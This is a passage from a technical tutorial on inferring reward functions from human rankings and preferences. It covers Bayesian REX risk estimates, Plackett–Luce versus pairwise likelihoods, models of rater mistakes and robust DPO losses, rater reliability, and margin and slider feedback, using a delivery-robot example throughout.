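Because return is linear in the reward weights w, a policy's average return over the posterior equals its return under the average weights. A policy that maximises the posterior mean reward therefore maximises expected return over the posterior. Policies trained on the mean reward beat the best demonstration in all five games Brown and colleagues tried, and beat T-REX in three. Policies trained on the single most probable reward did about as well in most games but much worse in Enduro, where the score was 135, compared with 488 for the mean reward.

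### Judging a policy by its 5th percentile

The program can also use the posterior to judge a policy before anyone relies on it. It runs the policy several times, averages the feature totals, and multiplies them by each sampled w to get one possible return per sample. The mean of these returns shows how good the policy probably is. The 5th percentile is a pessimistic estimate that the true return should exceed with 95% probability if the posterior is right.

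The two measures can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy for the delivery robot makes six deliveries and enters six puddles, while another makes one delivery and stays dry. Under the 85%, 14% and 1% posterior, the first has the higher mean return, 0.94 against 0.75. But its 5th percentile return is 0, against 0.71 for the second, so the second ranks higher on the pessimistic measure. The owner would also prefer the second, because for the owner six deliveries and six puddles cancel out.

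For Beam Rider, a game about shooting alien ships, Brown and colleagues evaluated four versions of a program, each trained on the true score for a different length of time. They also evaluated a policy that does nothing, which keeps the game going until the emulator times out.

| Policy | Predicted mean | Predicted 5th percentile | True score | Average length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 training updates | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
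| 325 updates | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| 800 updates | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| 1,450 updates | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

Both measures put the four trained versions in the right order. Doing nothing has the highest mean, probably because better demonstrations also tended to last longer, so many sampled reward functions give a small positive reward for every step survived. This adds up over 99,994 steps. Other samples give a small negative reward per step, which also adds up, and the 5th percentile reflects this. Requiring the worst demonstration to have a non-negative return may contribute to the bias towards long games.

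The warning failed in Seaquest, a submarine game. The idle policy's true score was again zero, but its 5th percentile was 842.5, compared with about 25 for the best trained version. Nearly all the sampled reward functions favoured survival, since no demonstration showed a long and pointless survival. A pessimistic estimate only helps if the posterior still contains reward functions that give the bad policy a low score. When Brown and colleagues added one ranked example of doing nothing, the idle policy's predicted mean fell from 2,472 to −322.

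Run length also distorted the predicted returns in Space Invaders. A human player who hid behind a barrier and scored nothing got a higher predicted return than one who shot some of the aliens, because the hiding player's run lasted longer. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each run, the three highest-scoring runs had the highest predicted returns.

The estimates are also less reliable for policies trained on the learned reward. In one Beam Rider comparison over 2,000 steps, such a policy scored 649, while a policy trained on the true score reached 2,135. Yet Bayesian REX gave the weaker policy nearly twice the predicted mean and twice the 5th percentile. This is unsurprising, because training on a learned reward reinforces whatever that reward overvalues.

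Brown and colleagues note that their bounds hold only if the features are good, the sampler explores the posterior properly and the labels are accurate. Pre-training raises another concern because the same ranking is used to help select the features and then to weight them. The posterior treats the features as known, so it omits uncertainty about whether the network learned the right ones.

### When one ranking counts as many labels

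A more general reason for overconfidence is that these methods split a ranking into pairs. Multiplying the probabilities of all the labels assumes that each label is an independent judgement. But in a ranking, B ≻ A and A ≻ C imply B ≻ C, and the product still counts all three as separate evidence. Similarly, misjudging one run out of 12 can make up to 11 of the 66 labels wrong, which the model treats as 11 independent errors.

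Counting evidence more than once makes a posterior too narrow. Entering each of the delivery robot's three labels twice would raise the probability of W1 from 85% to 97%, although the owner has expressed no new opinion. The problem would be much worse if a learner built its posterior from thousands of T-REX's snippet pairs, which all come from the same 12 demonstrations. Bayesian REX uses snippets only to train the features and computes its posterior from the 66 labels on full runs.

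The Plackett–Luce model avoids the double counting by giving a probability to the ranking as a whole. It assumes that a person picks the best trajectory from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For a ranking τ₁ ≻ τ₂ ≻ … ≻ τ_m,

P(ranking | w) = Π_k exp(β w·Φ_k) / Σ_{j ≥ k} exp(β w·Φ_j),

where k runs from 1 to m and Φ_k is the vector of feature totals for τ_k. With two trajectories this is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. For the ranking B, A, C, candidate W1 gives a probability of 0.77 that the owner picks B first, and 0.80 that they then pick A over C, or 0.62 altogether. The probabilities of all six possible rankings add up to one. The pairwise product lacks this property, because it also spends some probability on circular sets of labels that no ranking can produce.

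In this example the choice of model hardly matters. For three runs, both models give 85%, 14% and 1%. If the owner also correctly ranks D last, the pairwise product gives 83.2%, 16.2% and 0.6%, and Plackett–Luce gives 81.5%, 17.3% and 1.2%.

Longer and noisier rankings can produce a much larger gap. Suppose that rankings really follow the Plackett–Luce model, with β close to zero. The sharpness of the Plackett–Luce likelihood around its peak, which determines how wide the posterior is, is then proportional to

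(m − H_m) / (m − 1), with H_m = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m.

The pairwise product has a sharpness of m/4 in the same units for m trajectories. Both formulas give 0.5 for two trajectories, but for 12 the pairwise formula gives 3 and the other gives 0.81, so the pairwise posterior is about half as wide as it should be. The gap closes as rankings become more reliable, because comparisons between neighbours then provide most of the information in both models.

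Plackett–Luce makes its own questionable assumption that people build a list from the top down. Someone who starts by setting aside the worst run would produce rankings with somewhat different probabilities. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also points out that ranking a long list takes more effort than comparing two items.

### Whole lists or pairs in practice

Splitting rankings into pairs is nevertheless common. Tang and Feng note in *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) that the developers of the language model InstructGPT collected rankings of several responses and converted them into all possible pairs, and that this kind of reduction can distort the preferences.

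In theory, learning from a whole ranked list is better than splitting it into pairs. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that reward is linear in known features. They prove that the maximum-likelihood weights converge on the true ones with either method, but that with plenty of data the estimates from whole lists vary less. Splitting therefore makes the estimate less precise, even though the pairwise likelihood makes it look more precise.

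Longer lists should also help, but earlier guarantees for learning from rankings did not improve with the length of the list, and some got worse. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, removed this oddity with an algorithm that chooses which items a person should rank together, favouring groups about which it is most uncertain on average. If there are d features and the person ranks K items in each of T rounds, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most about

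d / √(KT),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from pairs to lists of eight halves this limit. In their experiments, longer lists did improve the results. But when Lee and colleagues tried the algorithm both ways, splitting the lists into pairs performed better than the full Plackett–Luce likelihood and took less computation.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared two ways of training rewards on ranked lists, using Plackett–Luce or splitting the lists into pairs, and found that neither was clearly better. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked images of a simulated robot arm by how close it was to opening a drawer, closing a door or pressing a button, and the rewards were trained on lists of three, four or five images. Splitting had the higher average success rate in six of the nine comparisons and Plackett–Luce in the other three. The largest gap was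 on the button task with lists of five, where Plackett–Luce succeeded 26% of the time and split pairs 7%, but even this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

With five training runs per setting, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also measured how well the robot performed, which the theoretical guarantees also concern. A method can find good weights and still be far too confident in them. This overconfidence matters little when training a robot on a single best estimate, but it matters a lot when using a 5th percentile to warn of danger.

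### Using the posterior to choose comparisons

Bayesian REX takes its demonstrations as given, but a learner can also use its posterior to decide what to show the rater next. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) starts with a posterior from existing labels, covering both the reward and how the environment responds to actions. In each round, the program draws two samples from this posterior, works out the best policy for each, runs both policies and asks a rater which trajectory is better. If the samples imply different behaviour, the answer helps to tell them apart. This requires solving two planning problems per round, which Bayesian REX avoids.

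Agnihotri and colleagues prove that the final policy's expected shortfall from the best policy shrinks at least as fast as about

√(S²AH³ / K),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of each trajectory and K the number of rounds. Four times as many rounds halve the limit. More existing labels and a more competent rater lower it further. For comparison, *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) establishes that posterior sampling reaches the best possible rate under any prior, but in that setting the learner observes numerical rewards instead of preferences.

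The guarantee for preferences assumes exact samples from the posterior, which are hard to compute. Agnihotri and colleagues approximate them by leaving out a random share of the labels, slightly disturbing the prior and finding the best fit to what remains. In two small control tasks, the approximate version came closer to the best policy than two earlier methods did. It requires the values of β and of a second number that measures how close the rater's idea of the reward is to the true one.

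## Modelling labelling mistakes explicitly

The Bradley–Terry model allows for errors, but mainly on close pairs. People also make mistakes unrelated to how close a pair is, such as pressing the wrong button or mixing up two recordings.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner compares a run that makes six deliveries and enters no puddles with one that makes no deliveries and enters six puddles. Under the true weights, the two returns differ by 8.5. At β = 2, the chance of a wrong label under the model is one in 23 million. Someone labelling a long queue of recordings will make mistakes far more often than that.

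### What one flipped label does

Write ΔΦ for the difference vector of a pair and x for β w·ΔΦ. A correct label then has likelihood σ(x), and the reversed label has likelihood σ(−x). The second is e^(−x) times the first, so

log σ(−x) − log σ(x) = −x.

Flipping the label lowers the log-likelihood of w by exactly x. The log-odds between two candidates w₁ and w₂ therefore change by

−β(w₁ − w₂)·ΔΦ.

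This has no upper limit, because the change grows in proportion to the difference between the two runs.

In the earlier example with three candidate weight vectors, the correct labels gave the true candidate, W1, a probability of 85%. Suppose the owner reverses A ≻ C, whose difference vector is (−1, −2). The value of x is 1.41 under W1 and −2 under W2, the candidate that gives puddles zero weight. The log-odds of W1 against W2 therefore fall by 3.41, which divides the odds by 30. W1 drops from 85% to 11%, while W2 rises to 55% and W3, the candidate that rewards puddles, rises to 35%.

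A and C are fairly close, and the model gives an error in comparing them a probability of one in five. W3 gives the superb and dreadful runs equal returns, so it predicts either label with probability one half, and flipping that label changes the odds between W1 and W3 by a factor of 23 million. Each correct repeat of the comparison only doubles the odds in favour of W1, so the owner would have to answer correctly 24 times to outweigh one mistake.

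### A minimum probability of error

The usual remedy is to assume that the owner first judges the pair as the Bradley–Terry model describes, and then records the opposite answer with a fixed probability ε, the mistake rate. The likelihood of a label becomes (1 − ε)σ(x) + ε(1 − σ(x)), or

P(B ≻ A | w) = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(β w·(Φ_B − Φ_A)).

This probability never falls below ε or rises above 1 − ε. A flip can therefore change the likelihood of any one candidate by a factor of at most (1 − ε)/ε, up or down, and the odds between two candidates by at most ((1 − ε)/ε)², which is 81 for ε = 0.1. Flipping the preference between the superb and dreadful runs now changes the odds between W1 and W3 by a factor of only 9, and three correct answers outweigh the wrong one.

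For the original three labels, with β = 2, the posterior probabilities are:

| Candidate | ε = 0, labels correct | ε = 0, A–C flipped | ε = 0.1, labels correct | ε = 0.1, A–C flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 (dislikes puddles) | 85% | 11% | 71% | 14% |
| W2 (ignores puddles) | 14% | 55% | 21% | 51% |
| W3 (likes puddles) | 1% | 35% | 7% | 35% |

The flip now changes the odds between W1 and W2 by a factor of 12 instead of 30, but the true candidate still ends up last. The model reduces the effect of the wrong label, but three labels are too few to undo it because the other two don't contradict the wrong one.

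More labels help, but here they help the plain Bradley–Terry model more. If the owner compares A and C twice more and gets both right, W1 recovers to 90% with ε = 0 and to 77% with ε = 0.1. Allowing for mistakes also gives correct labels less weight, which can do more harm than good on close pairs.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues made a well-known early use of this idea in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers completely at random. Half of all random answers are right, so this corresponds to ε = 0.05. They reasoned that human raters have a constant probability of error, even when the difference in reward is extreme. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, includes simulated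 teachers with both kinds of error, one governed by β and the other by a separate flip probability.

### Telling β and ε apart

Close pairs alone aren't enough to estimate the two parameters separately. The three raters below all reverse about 20% of pairs whose returns differ by 0.71, and they can be told apart only on pairs with wider gaps.

| Rater | Errors at a gap of 0.71 | Errors at 1.42 | Errors at 2.13 |
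|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, ε = 0 | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| β = 2.8, ε = 0.1 | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| β = ∞, ε = 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how well people and animals perceive physical differences, have long dealt with the same problem. They call a moment of inattention a lapse. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that if lapses are equally common at every level of difficulty, a 5% lapse rate caps accuracy at 97.5%, since half the guesses made during lapses are correct. This cap corresponds to 1 − ε. Researchers can measure it with catch trials, questions so easy that only an inattentive person should get them wrong.

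Measuring a rater's mistake rate requires comparisons that are easy enough. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts only errors that remain once accuracy reaches its cap, because mistakes on the easiest items in a test may reflect poor perception. In the table, the second rater reverses 10% of pairs at the widest gap, but a rater with β = 1 and no mistake rate would reverse 11%. Errors at that gap alone therefore can't show whether someone has a mistake rate. At a much wider gap, such as the one between the superb and dreadful runs, the second rater would still err 10% of the time, while the rater with β = 1 would almost never err.

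Estimating ε also requires enough questions. In *Psychophysics with children*, each participant had 16 catch trials, so one wrong answer implied a lapse rate of 12.5%, equivalent to an ε of about 6%. Adaptive tests, which concentrate on difficult items, typically provide no information about the cap. The same should hold for a reward learner that chooses its own comparisons, because the questions that best narrow down w are often close calls. It would have to include some obvious pairs to learn about ε.

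A reward learner doesn't know the true gaps and must estimate them from the same labels. A flexible reward function can fit the flipped labels too, so they no longer look like mistakes. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) therefore fits the reward on four parts of the data and estimates the flip rate on comparisons the fit did not use. Estimates from the training data came out too low. The procedure also averages over the scale of the reward, which serves as β, instead of fixing it at one value.

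A learner cannot distinguish a mistake rate of ε from one of 1 − ε, even with unlimited data, because reversing the sign of every reward weight and replacing ε with 1 − ε leaves the probability of every label unchanged. The learner therefore has to assume that labels are right more often than wrong.

### Setting either one badly

If β is too high, the learner draws strong conclusions from weak evidence. With β = 10 and ε = 0, the flipped A–C label leaves the true candidate with less than 0.1% probability. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that assuming too high a β also worsened reward inference in experiments with short-sighted demonstrations. If β is too low, the learner learns too little from each label. With β = 0.5, three correct labels raise W1 to only 46%, compared with 85% at β = 2.

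Leaving out ε also distorts β. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the second rater's widest pairs can only account for the 10% error rate if β is close to 1. It then predicts a 33% error rate on the closest pairs, where the rater's error rate is 20%. Psychophysicists avoid a similar bias by estimating the lapse rate along with the other parameters. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments*, for example, lets it vary between 0 and 0.1.

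Setting ε too high weakens the effect of correct labels. With ε = 0.3 and β = 2, the three correct labels leave W1 at 50%, and at ε = 0.5 no label has any effect. Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also indicate that assuming a positive flip rate can make a method less accurate.

### Correcting the loss

Much recent work on mistaken labels concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training a language model on pairs of replies without fitting a separate reward model. Its loss has the Bradley–Terry form, with the trained model's probabilities in place of the reward, so corrections to this loss also apply to reward learning.

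Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the mistake-rate likelihood and compare two alternatives. Write L for the ordinary loss on the label as recorded and L′ for the loss on its reverse. Label smoothing, which practitioners already used under the name conservative DPO, takes a weighted average:

(1 − ε)L + εL′.

Chowdhury and colleagues' own loss, robust DPO, subtracts the second term and rescales:

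[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

If labels flip at random with probability ε, the average of this expression equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. The other two lack this property, but if the model and ε are correct, maximising the mistake-rate likelihood still leads to weights that give the true preferences as data accumulate.

Being right on average doesn't protect against an individual mistake. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that their loss pushes harder in the wrong direction on each flipped label, and relies on the correct labels to push harder still the other way. Treating each loss as a negative log-likelihood, with β = 2 and ε = 0.1, one flip changes the odds in the delivery example by these factors:

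| Method | A–C flipped, W1 against W2 | Superb and dreadful runs flipped, W1 against W3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 30 | 23 million |
| Label smoothing | 15 | 790,000 |
| Robust DPO loss | 71 | 1.6 billion |
| Mistake-rate likelihood | 12 | 9 |

So the robust DPO loss is a poor choice when there are only a few labels. The errors average out in a large dataset, but this takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as clean data would. That is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. The theory also assumes that the learner knows ε, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that both corrections slow the decline in performance as the share of flipped labels rises to 30%, but do not stop it.

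The mistake-rate likelihood behaves differently because it gives less and less weight to a label that looks implausible. If the current model gives a recorded label probability p, the label's weight in Bradley–Terry training is 1 − p, which approaches 1 for the least plausible labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, show that a mistake rate multiplies this weight by

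(1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε].

With ε = 0.1, the weight of a label with p = 0.5 falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and that of a label with p = 0.01 falls from 0.99 to 0.07. If the learner's reward is badly wrong, it can assign correct labels low probability and so give them almost no weight. The result can therefore depend on the starting point, unlike in a plain Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards, whose likelihood has no local maxima other than the global one.

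Xu and colleagues also replace the single ε with a separate flip probability for each pair. They predict it from the lengths of the two replies, the text's likely difficulty, and how clearly the model distinguishes the replies. If the predicted probability exceeds one half, training treats the label as reversed. This method suits errors that depend on what the rater is looking at, which *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies in control tasks. But it requires the right list of features, and it lets the program account for any label that the reward doesn't fit by raising the flip probability instead of changing the reward.

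Other successors relax the assumption of a single flip rate. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows different flip rates in the two directions and learns a weight for each label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* also weights labels individually, but with 40% of labels wrong, its relative error was only slightly lower than that of a method with one flip rate (0.612 against 0.634).

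*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proves that under ordinary DPO, label smoothing and robust DPO, a flipped label keeps its influence however implausible it becomes. Under the paper's alternative, Hölder-DPO, that influence shrinks to zero in proportion to p^γ, where γ is a positive number that the user sets. The paper also uses the fitted model to estimate ε without any labels known to be clean. If flipped labels hardly affect the fit, the model describes only the remaining share of the data, whose size reveals ε.

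This estimate assumes that the correct model gives flipped labels almost no probability. That would be true of the superb and dreadful runs, but W1 gives the wrong label C ≻ A a probability of 0.20. The estimate also depends on γ. In a test with 40% of labels flipped, it was 24% at the default setting and up to 44% at others, although it was nearly exact on a second dataset. These are reasons for caution about Fujisawa and colleagues' estimate that about 25% of labels are wrong in Anthropic's HH dataset, a widely used collection of human judgements about chatbot replies.

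### Removing or reversing suspect labels

The same fitted model can also pick out individual implausible labels. Fujisawa and colleagues sort the labels by plausibility and remove the least plausible share, using ε as the cut-off. Removing these labels from the HH dataset improved every training method they tried. They inspected the removed examples and found many harmful requests where both replies gave information that a chatbot should refuse to give. A rater choosing between two bad replies may be inconsistent without making a mistake, so "implausible" is a safer description than "mistaken".

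Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, apply filtering to robots that learn while people are still supplying labels. It relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. At each update, the method works as follows:

1. Compute −ln p for each label, where p is the probability that the current reward model gives it.
2. Keep the label if this number is below a threshold. The threshold depends on the largest loss among the labels kept last time, plus an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as training goes on.
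3. Reverse the label if the number exceeds 3 ln 10, which means that the model gave it a probability below one in a thousand.
4. Leave out everything in between, and train on the rest.

A poor reward model would discard good labels and then learn from what was left. Cheng and colleagues therefore give the model a warm start. Before any labels arrive, they train it to predict a measure of how novel each state is. Both thresholds and the warm start helped in a button-pressing task with 30% wrong labels, whereas label smoothing hardly did. They also tried the method with five students with no background in robotics, who supplied 100 labels. The simulated robot learned to do consecutive backflips, even though nearly 40% of the labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts. Some of that disagreement may reflect different ideas of a good backflip.

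Filtering works only when the labels are redundant. In the delivery example, the flipped label C ≻ A agrees with the other two labels, and W2 gives each of the three a probability of at least 0.88, so a filter would remove none of them.

Pairs can also be screened by how much a wrong label could affect the fit, rather than by how plausible the label is. Because a flip changes the log-likelihood by −β w·ΔΦ, it shifts the gradient by −βΔΦ, whatever the current weights are. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use the corresponding property of DPO to defend against deliberate label reversals, removing or down-weighting the K pairs with the greatest potential impact. This limits what an attacker can achieve with up to K flips, but the most influential pairs may also be the most informative, and their analysis counts the bias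 from removing them separately.

In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) put all the preferred trajectories in one set and all the rejected ones in another, train a network to tell the sets apart, and reward behaviour that resembles the preferred set as a whole. One wrong label only adds a misplaced trajectory to each set. The method assumes that preferred trajectories have something recognisable in common. It also discards information about which runs the rater compared with each other, so run A of the delivery robot, which beats C and loses to B, would belong to both sets.

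### Estimating each rater's reliability

Some raters are usually more careful than others, and a single ε can't represent those differences. Crowd-BT, a 2013 model, gives each rater a separate probability of answering correctly (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Finding the Signal in the Spam*). Its likelihood has the same form as the mistake-rate likelihood, with a different ε for each rater.

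Shejole and colleagues instead give each rater their own β, between −1 and 1. A value of 0 means that the person answers at random, and a negative value means that they tend to prefer the worse item. The program alternates between estimating each rater's β from how well their answers agree with the current rewards and re-estimating the rewards with more weight on raters whose β is far from zero. As with a single β, it also has to fix the scale of the rewards. However, even with one β per person, the model still assigns almost no chance of error on an obvious pair to a generally careful rater who occasionally presses the wrong button.

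The gains on real data were small. In a dataset of 250,249 judgements about which of two people looks older, the method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for a plain Bradley–Terry model. The dataset's compilers had already removed careless raters, using pairs with large age gaps as catch trials. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, and Crowd-BT did slightly better still. The advantage became substantial when Shejole and colleagues added simulated raters who answered at random, always chose the same side or deliberately reversed their answers. Methods that estimate raters' reliability performed less well when each rater supplied only a few labels.

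Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, assume that the learner knows each rater's β in advance. They find that asking a less reliable rater can be more informative, because the frequency of that rater's errors indicates how close two items are in reward. This applies only to errors that depend on the reward gap. If a rater presses the wrong button 10% of the time regardless of the pair, those slips carry no information about the reward.

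A rater who is reliably wrong is as informative as one who is reliably right, if the learner can tell them apart. It can't do so from the labels alone, because flipping the sign of every reward and every rater's β leaves the likelihood unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) resolves the ambiguity by starting with equal trust in every rater and all rewards at zero. The first update is then close to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to all the labels, which moves the reward in the right direction when most raters are reliable. If most of them share the same misconception, the procedure moves the reward the wrong way and gives the raters who were right a negative β.

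## Adding information that an ordering leaves out

Even a complete, error-free ranking can give a learner too little information, because it doesn't show how much better one trajectory is than another. This matters whenever a robot has to trade one harm or benefit against another. A person can add the missing information by stating the size of the difference, by explaining a preference, or by demonstrating the task as well as judging it. All of these require more from the person than ranking does.

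In principle, the Bradley–Terry model can recover the size of a gap from how often people get the comparison wrong. But Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that most datasets contain only one comparison of any given pair, so there is no error rate to measure. Error rates also stop being informative once a gap is large. People nearly always prefer a chatbot reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important.

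The likelihood has the same limitation. If β times the gap is 5, a correct label has a probability of 99.3%. Making the gap ten times as large adds less than one percentage point, so correct labels are only weak evidence for the larger gap.

### When every label is right and the penalties are still wrong

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) illustrates the problem on a grid of nine squares. Grey squares are fine, orange squares are bad and red squares are slightly worse than orange. The learner sees a good trajectory τ₁, a bad trajectory τ₂ and a slightly worse trajectory τ₃, with all three correct labels. It should conclude that τ₁ is far better than τ₂ and that τ₂ is only slightly better than τ₃.

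The labels can't support that conclusion. Write a for the gap in return between τ₁ and τ₂, and b for the gap between τ₂ and τ₃. The likelihood is

σ(βa) · σ(βb) · σ(β(a + b)),

which stays the same if a and b trade places. A large gap followed by a small one is exactly as likely as the reverse. Papadimitriou and Brown ran the standard Bayesian method, the one behind Bayesian REX, 100 times on these labels, and the average weights missed the large gap.

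Their remedy starts with groups. Instead of comparing every pair, the person sorts the demonstrations into groups from best to worst, and every demonstration in a better group counts as preferred to every demonstration in a worse one. Each pair of groups k and ℓ also has a margin, m_kℓ, which changes the probability of a label to

P(τ_i ≻ τ_j) = σ(β(r_i − r_j) − m_kℓ),

where r is a trajectory's average reward per step, since runs differ in length. Without a margin, a pair whose scaled gap is 3 has a probability of 95%. With a margin of 3, the same pair has a probability of only 50%, and the learner has to widen the gap to 6 to get back to 95%. A larger margin therefore pushes two groups further apart.

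The method, PBICRL, also gives each feature a yes/no variable that records whether the feature is a constraint, meaning something the robot should avoid. If the feature is not a constraint, its penalty is exactly zero. A sampler that only adjusted penalties up and down would almost never set one to exactly zero, so it would leave small false penalties on harmless features. PBICRL alternates between switching a constraint on or off and adjusting a penalty, and accepts or rejects each change much as Bayesian REX does.

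In the main experiment, a simulated point moves across a plane to a goal and should avoid an orange region, with a true penalty of −10, and a red region, with a true penalty of −100. The learner already knows the rest of the reward, which depends on the distance to the goal and a deduction for each step before arrival. Papadimitriou and Brown supplied 60 demonstrations in each of three groups (good, bad and very bad) and averaged the results over five runs. The standard method wrongly attached penalties to the features it already knew. PBICRL with all margins at zero identified the two real constraints and estimated their penalties fairly closely, but it still underestimated the red region's penalty.

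The next step added the information that the gap between the bad and very bad groups is about four times the gap between the good and bad ones. A program tried various sets of margins, inferred the penalties for each, and kept the set that best reproduced this relationship. The margins in that set were 0 between good and bad, 2.9 between bad and very bad, and 6.0 between good and very bad. The inferred penalties were then considerably closer to the true ones than before.

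No person made the "four times" statement. It matches the groups' average rewards under the true weights, so the experiment shows what an accurate statement can achieve, but not whether people can supply one. That may be hard, because the averages depend on everything that happened in the runs, and a person who thought only about how serious each violation is would give the wrong ratio. Red is ten times as bad as orange here, but the ratio of the gaps is four. In a second task, with a robot arm and penalties of −20 and −100, the two gaps were roughly equal.

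The delivery robot shows how much a ratio adds, and what a wrong one does. Under the owner's true weights, the gap from B to A equals the gap from A to C. If the owner says so, then

w·(2, 1) = w·(−1, −2),

and together with the ranking this leaves only the true direction, in which a puddle is exactly as bad as a delivery is good. The ranking alone allowed anything from half as bad to twice as bad. But suppose the owner says that the first gap is twice the second. The equation now makes a puddle 0.8 times as bad as a delivery is good. That is a modest error, and no positive ratio could push the answer outside the range that the ranking allows. The learner has nevertheless exchanged a range that contained the truth for a single answer that is wrong. Margins in a likelihood have a softer effect, but the program still tunes them to match whatever ratio the person gives.

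Grouping also worsens the double counting that comes from splitting a ranking into pairs. Sorting 180 runs into three groups of 60 produces 10,800 labels from only 180 decisions. One very bad run placed in the good group wrongly outranks all 60 bad runs and the other 59 very bad runs.

Whether the extra precision is worth these risks depends on the task. If a robot can easily avoid both regions, a red penalty of −30 may produce the same route as −100, and the difference matters only when a short cut through red is tempting. Sometimes the missing fact isn't a size at all. In two simulated running tasks, PBICRL had to find the position beyond which a penalty applied. With 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations and no margins, its mean squared errors were 0.07 and 0.20. A method that learned from 200 supposedly good demonstrations, some of which broke the constraint, had errors of 70 and 103. (Papadimitriou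 and Brown also varied the number of demonstrations.)

### Graded answers

Another option is to ask about the size of the gap each time. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the choice between two trajectories with a slider that runs from −1 (strongly prefer Q) through 0 (no preference) to 1 (strongly prefer P). In their model, a person without noise sets the slider to

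ψ = (return of P − return of Q) / (αδ),

and stops at the ends. Here δ is the largest difference in return between any two available trajectories, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how readily this person uses the ends of the scale. The learner infers α along with the reward weights. A plain choice confines w to a half-space, but a slider position short of the ends gives an equation, so w must lie on a flat surface. For the delivery robot, two such answers would supply the ratio in the previous example, because αδ cancels.

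The slider still can't measure very large gaps, because every gap above αδ puts it at the end, where it gives only a lower limit on the gap's size. If a catastrophe sets the scale, ordinary differences fall near the middle, and on a slider with steps of 0.1 anything below 0.05 rounds to no preference.

Wilde and colleagues prove that without noise, slider answers never have a higher worst-case error than choices on the same questions. In a simulated driving task with ten features, they compared the learned weights with the true ones after 20 well-chosen questions. The cosine similarity was just under 0.8 for choices that allowed "about equal" and roughly 0.9 for sliders. These simulations added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the slider, but the best-fitting value in a pilot with three people was 0.35. In further simulations at 0.3, all methods did worse, but sliders kept an advantage.

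Two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, then compared the methods on a robot that serves a drink. After ten questions, rewards learned from sliders predicted participants' later slider answers much better than rewards learned from choices. Part of the advantage could come from testing on the same kind of answer, but rewards learned from sliders also better predicted a mixture of slider answers and choices. Participants' satisfaction with the robot's final behaviour did not differ significantly. It averaged 3.6 out of 5 for sliders and 3.9 for choices when questions were selected randomly, and 4.5 for sliders and 4.2 for choices when they were well chosen. Most people were fairly satisfied with either method, so the task may have been too easy to show a difference. Participants found sliders harder to use and didn't find them more expressive.

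Whitfill and Slocum use money as the scale. They asked five people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one chatbot reply with a better one, and collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers estimated that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better reply. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone, so the amounts were not just noise. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no method can always pick the best language model from comparisons of replies to the same prompt, because those comparisons don't show whether a gain on one prompt outweighs a loss on another.

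### Combining demonstrations with preferences

A demonstration carries a different kind of information, because it is a whole trajectory that the person chose to produce. In DemPref, a method from Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, demonstrations set the prior and comparisons refine it. The prior probability of w is proportional to

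exp(β_D w·ΣΦ),

where the sum adds the feature totals of all the demonstrations and β_D describes how well the person demonstrates.

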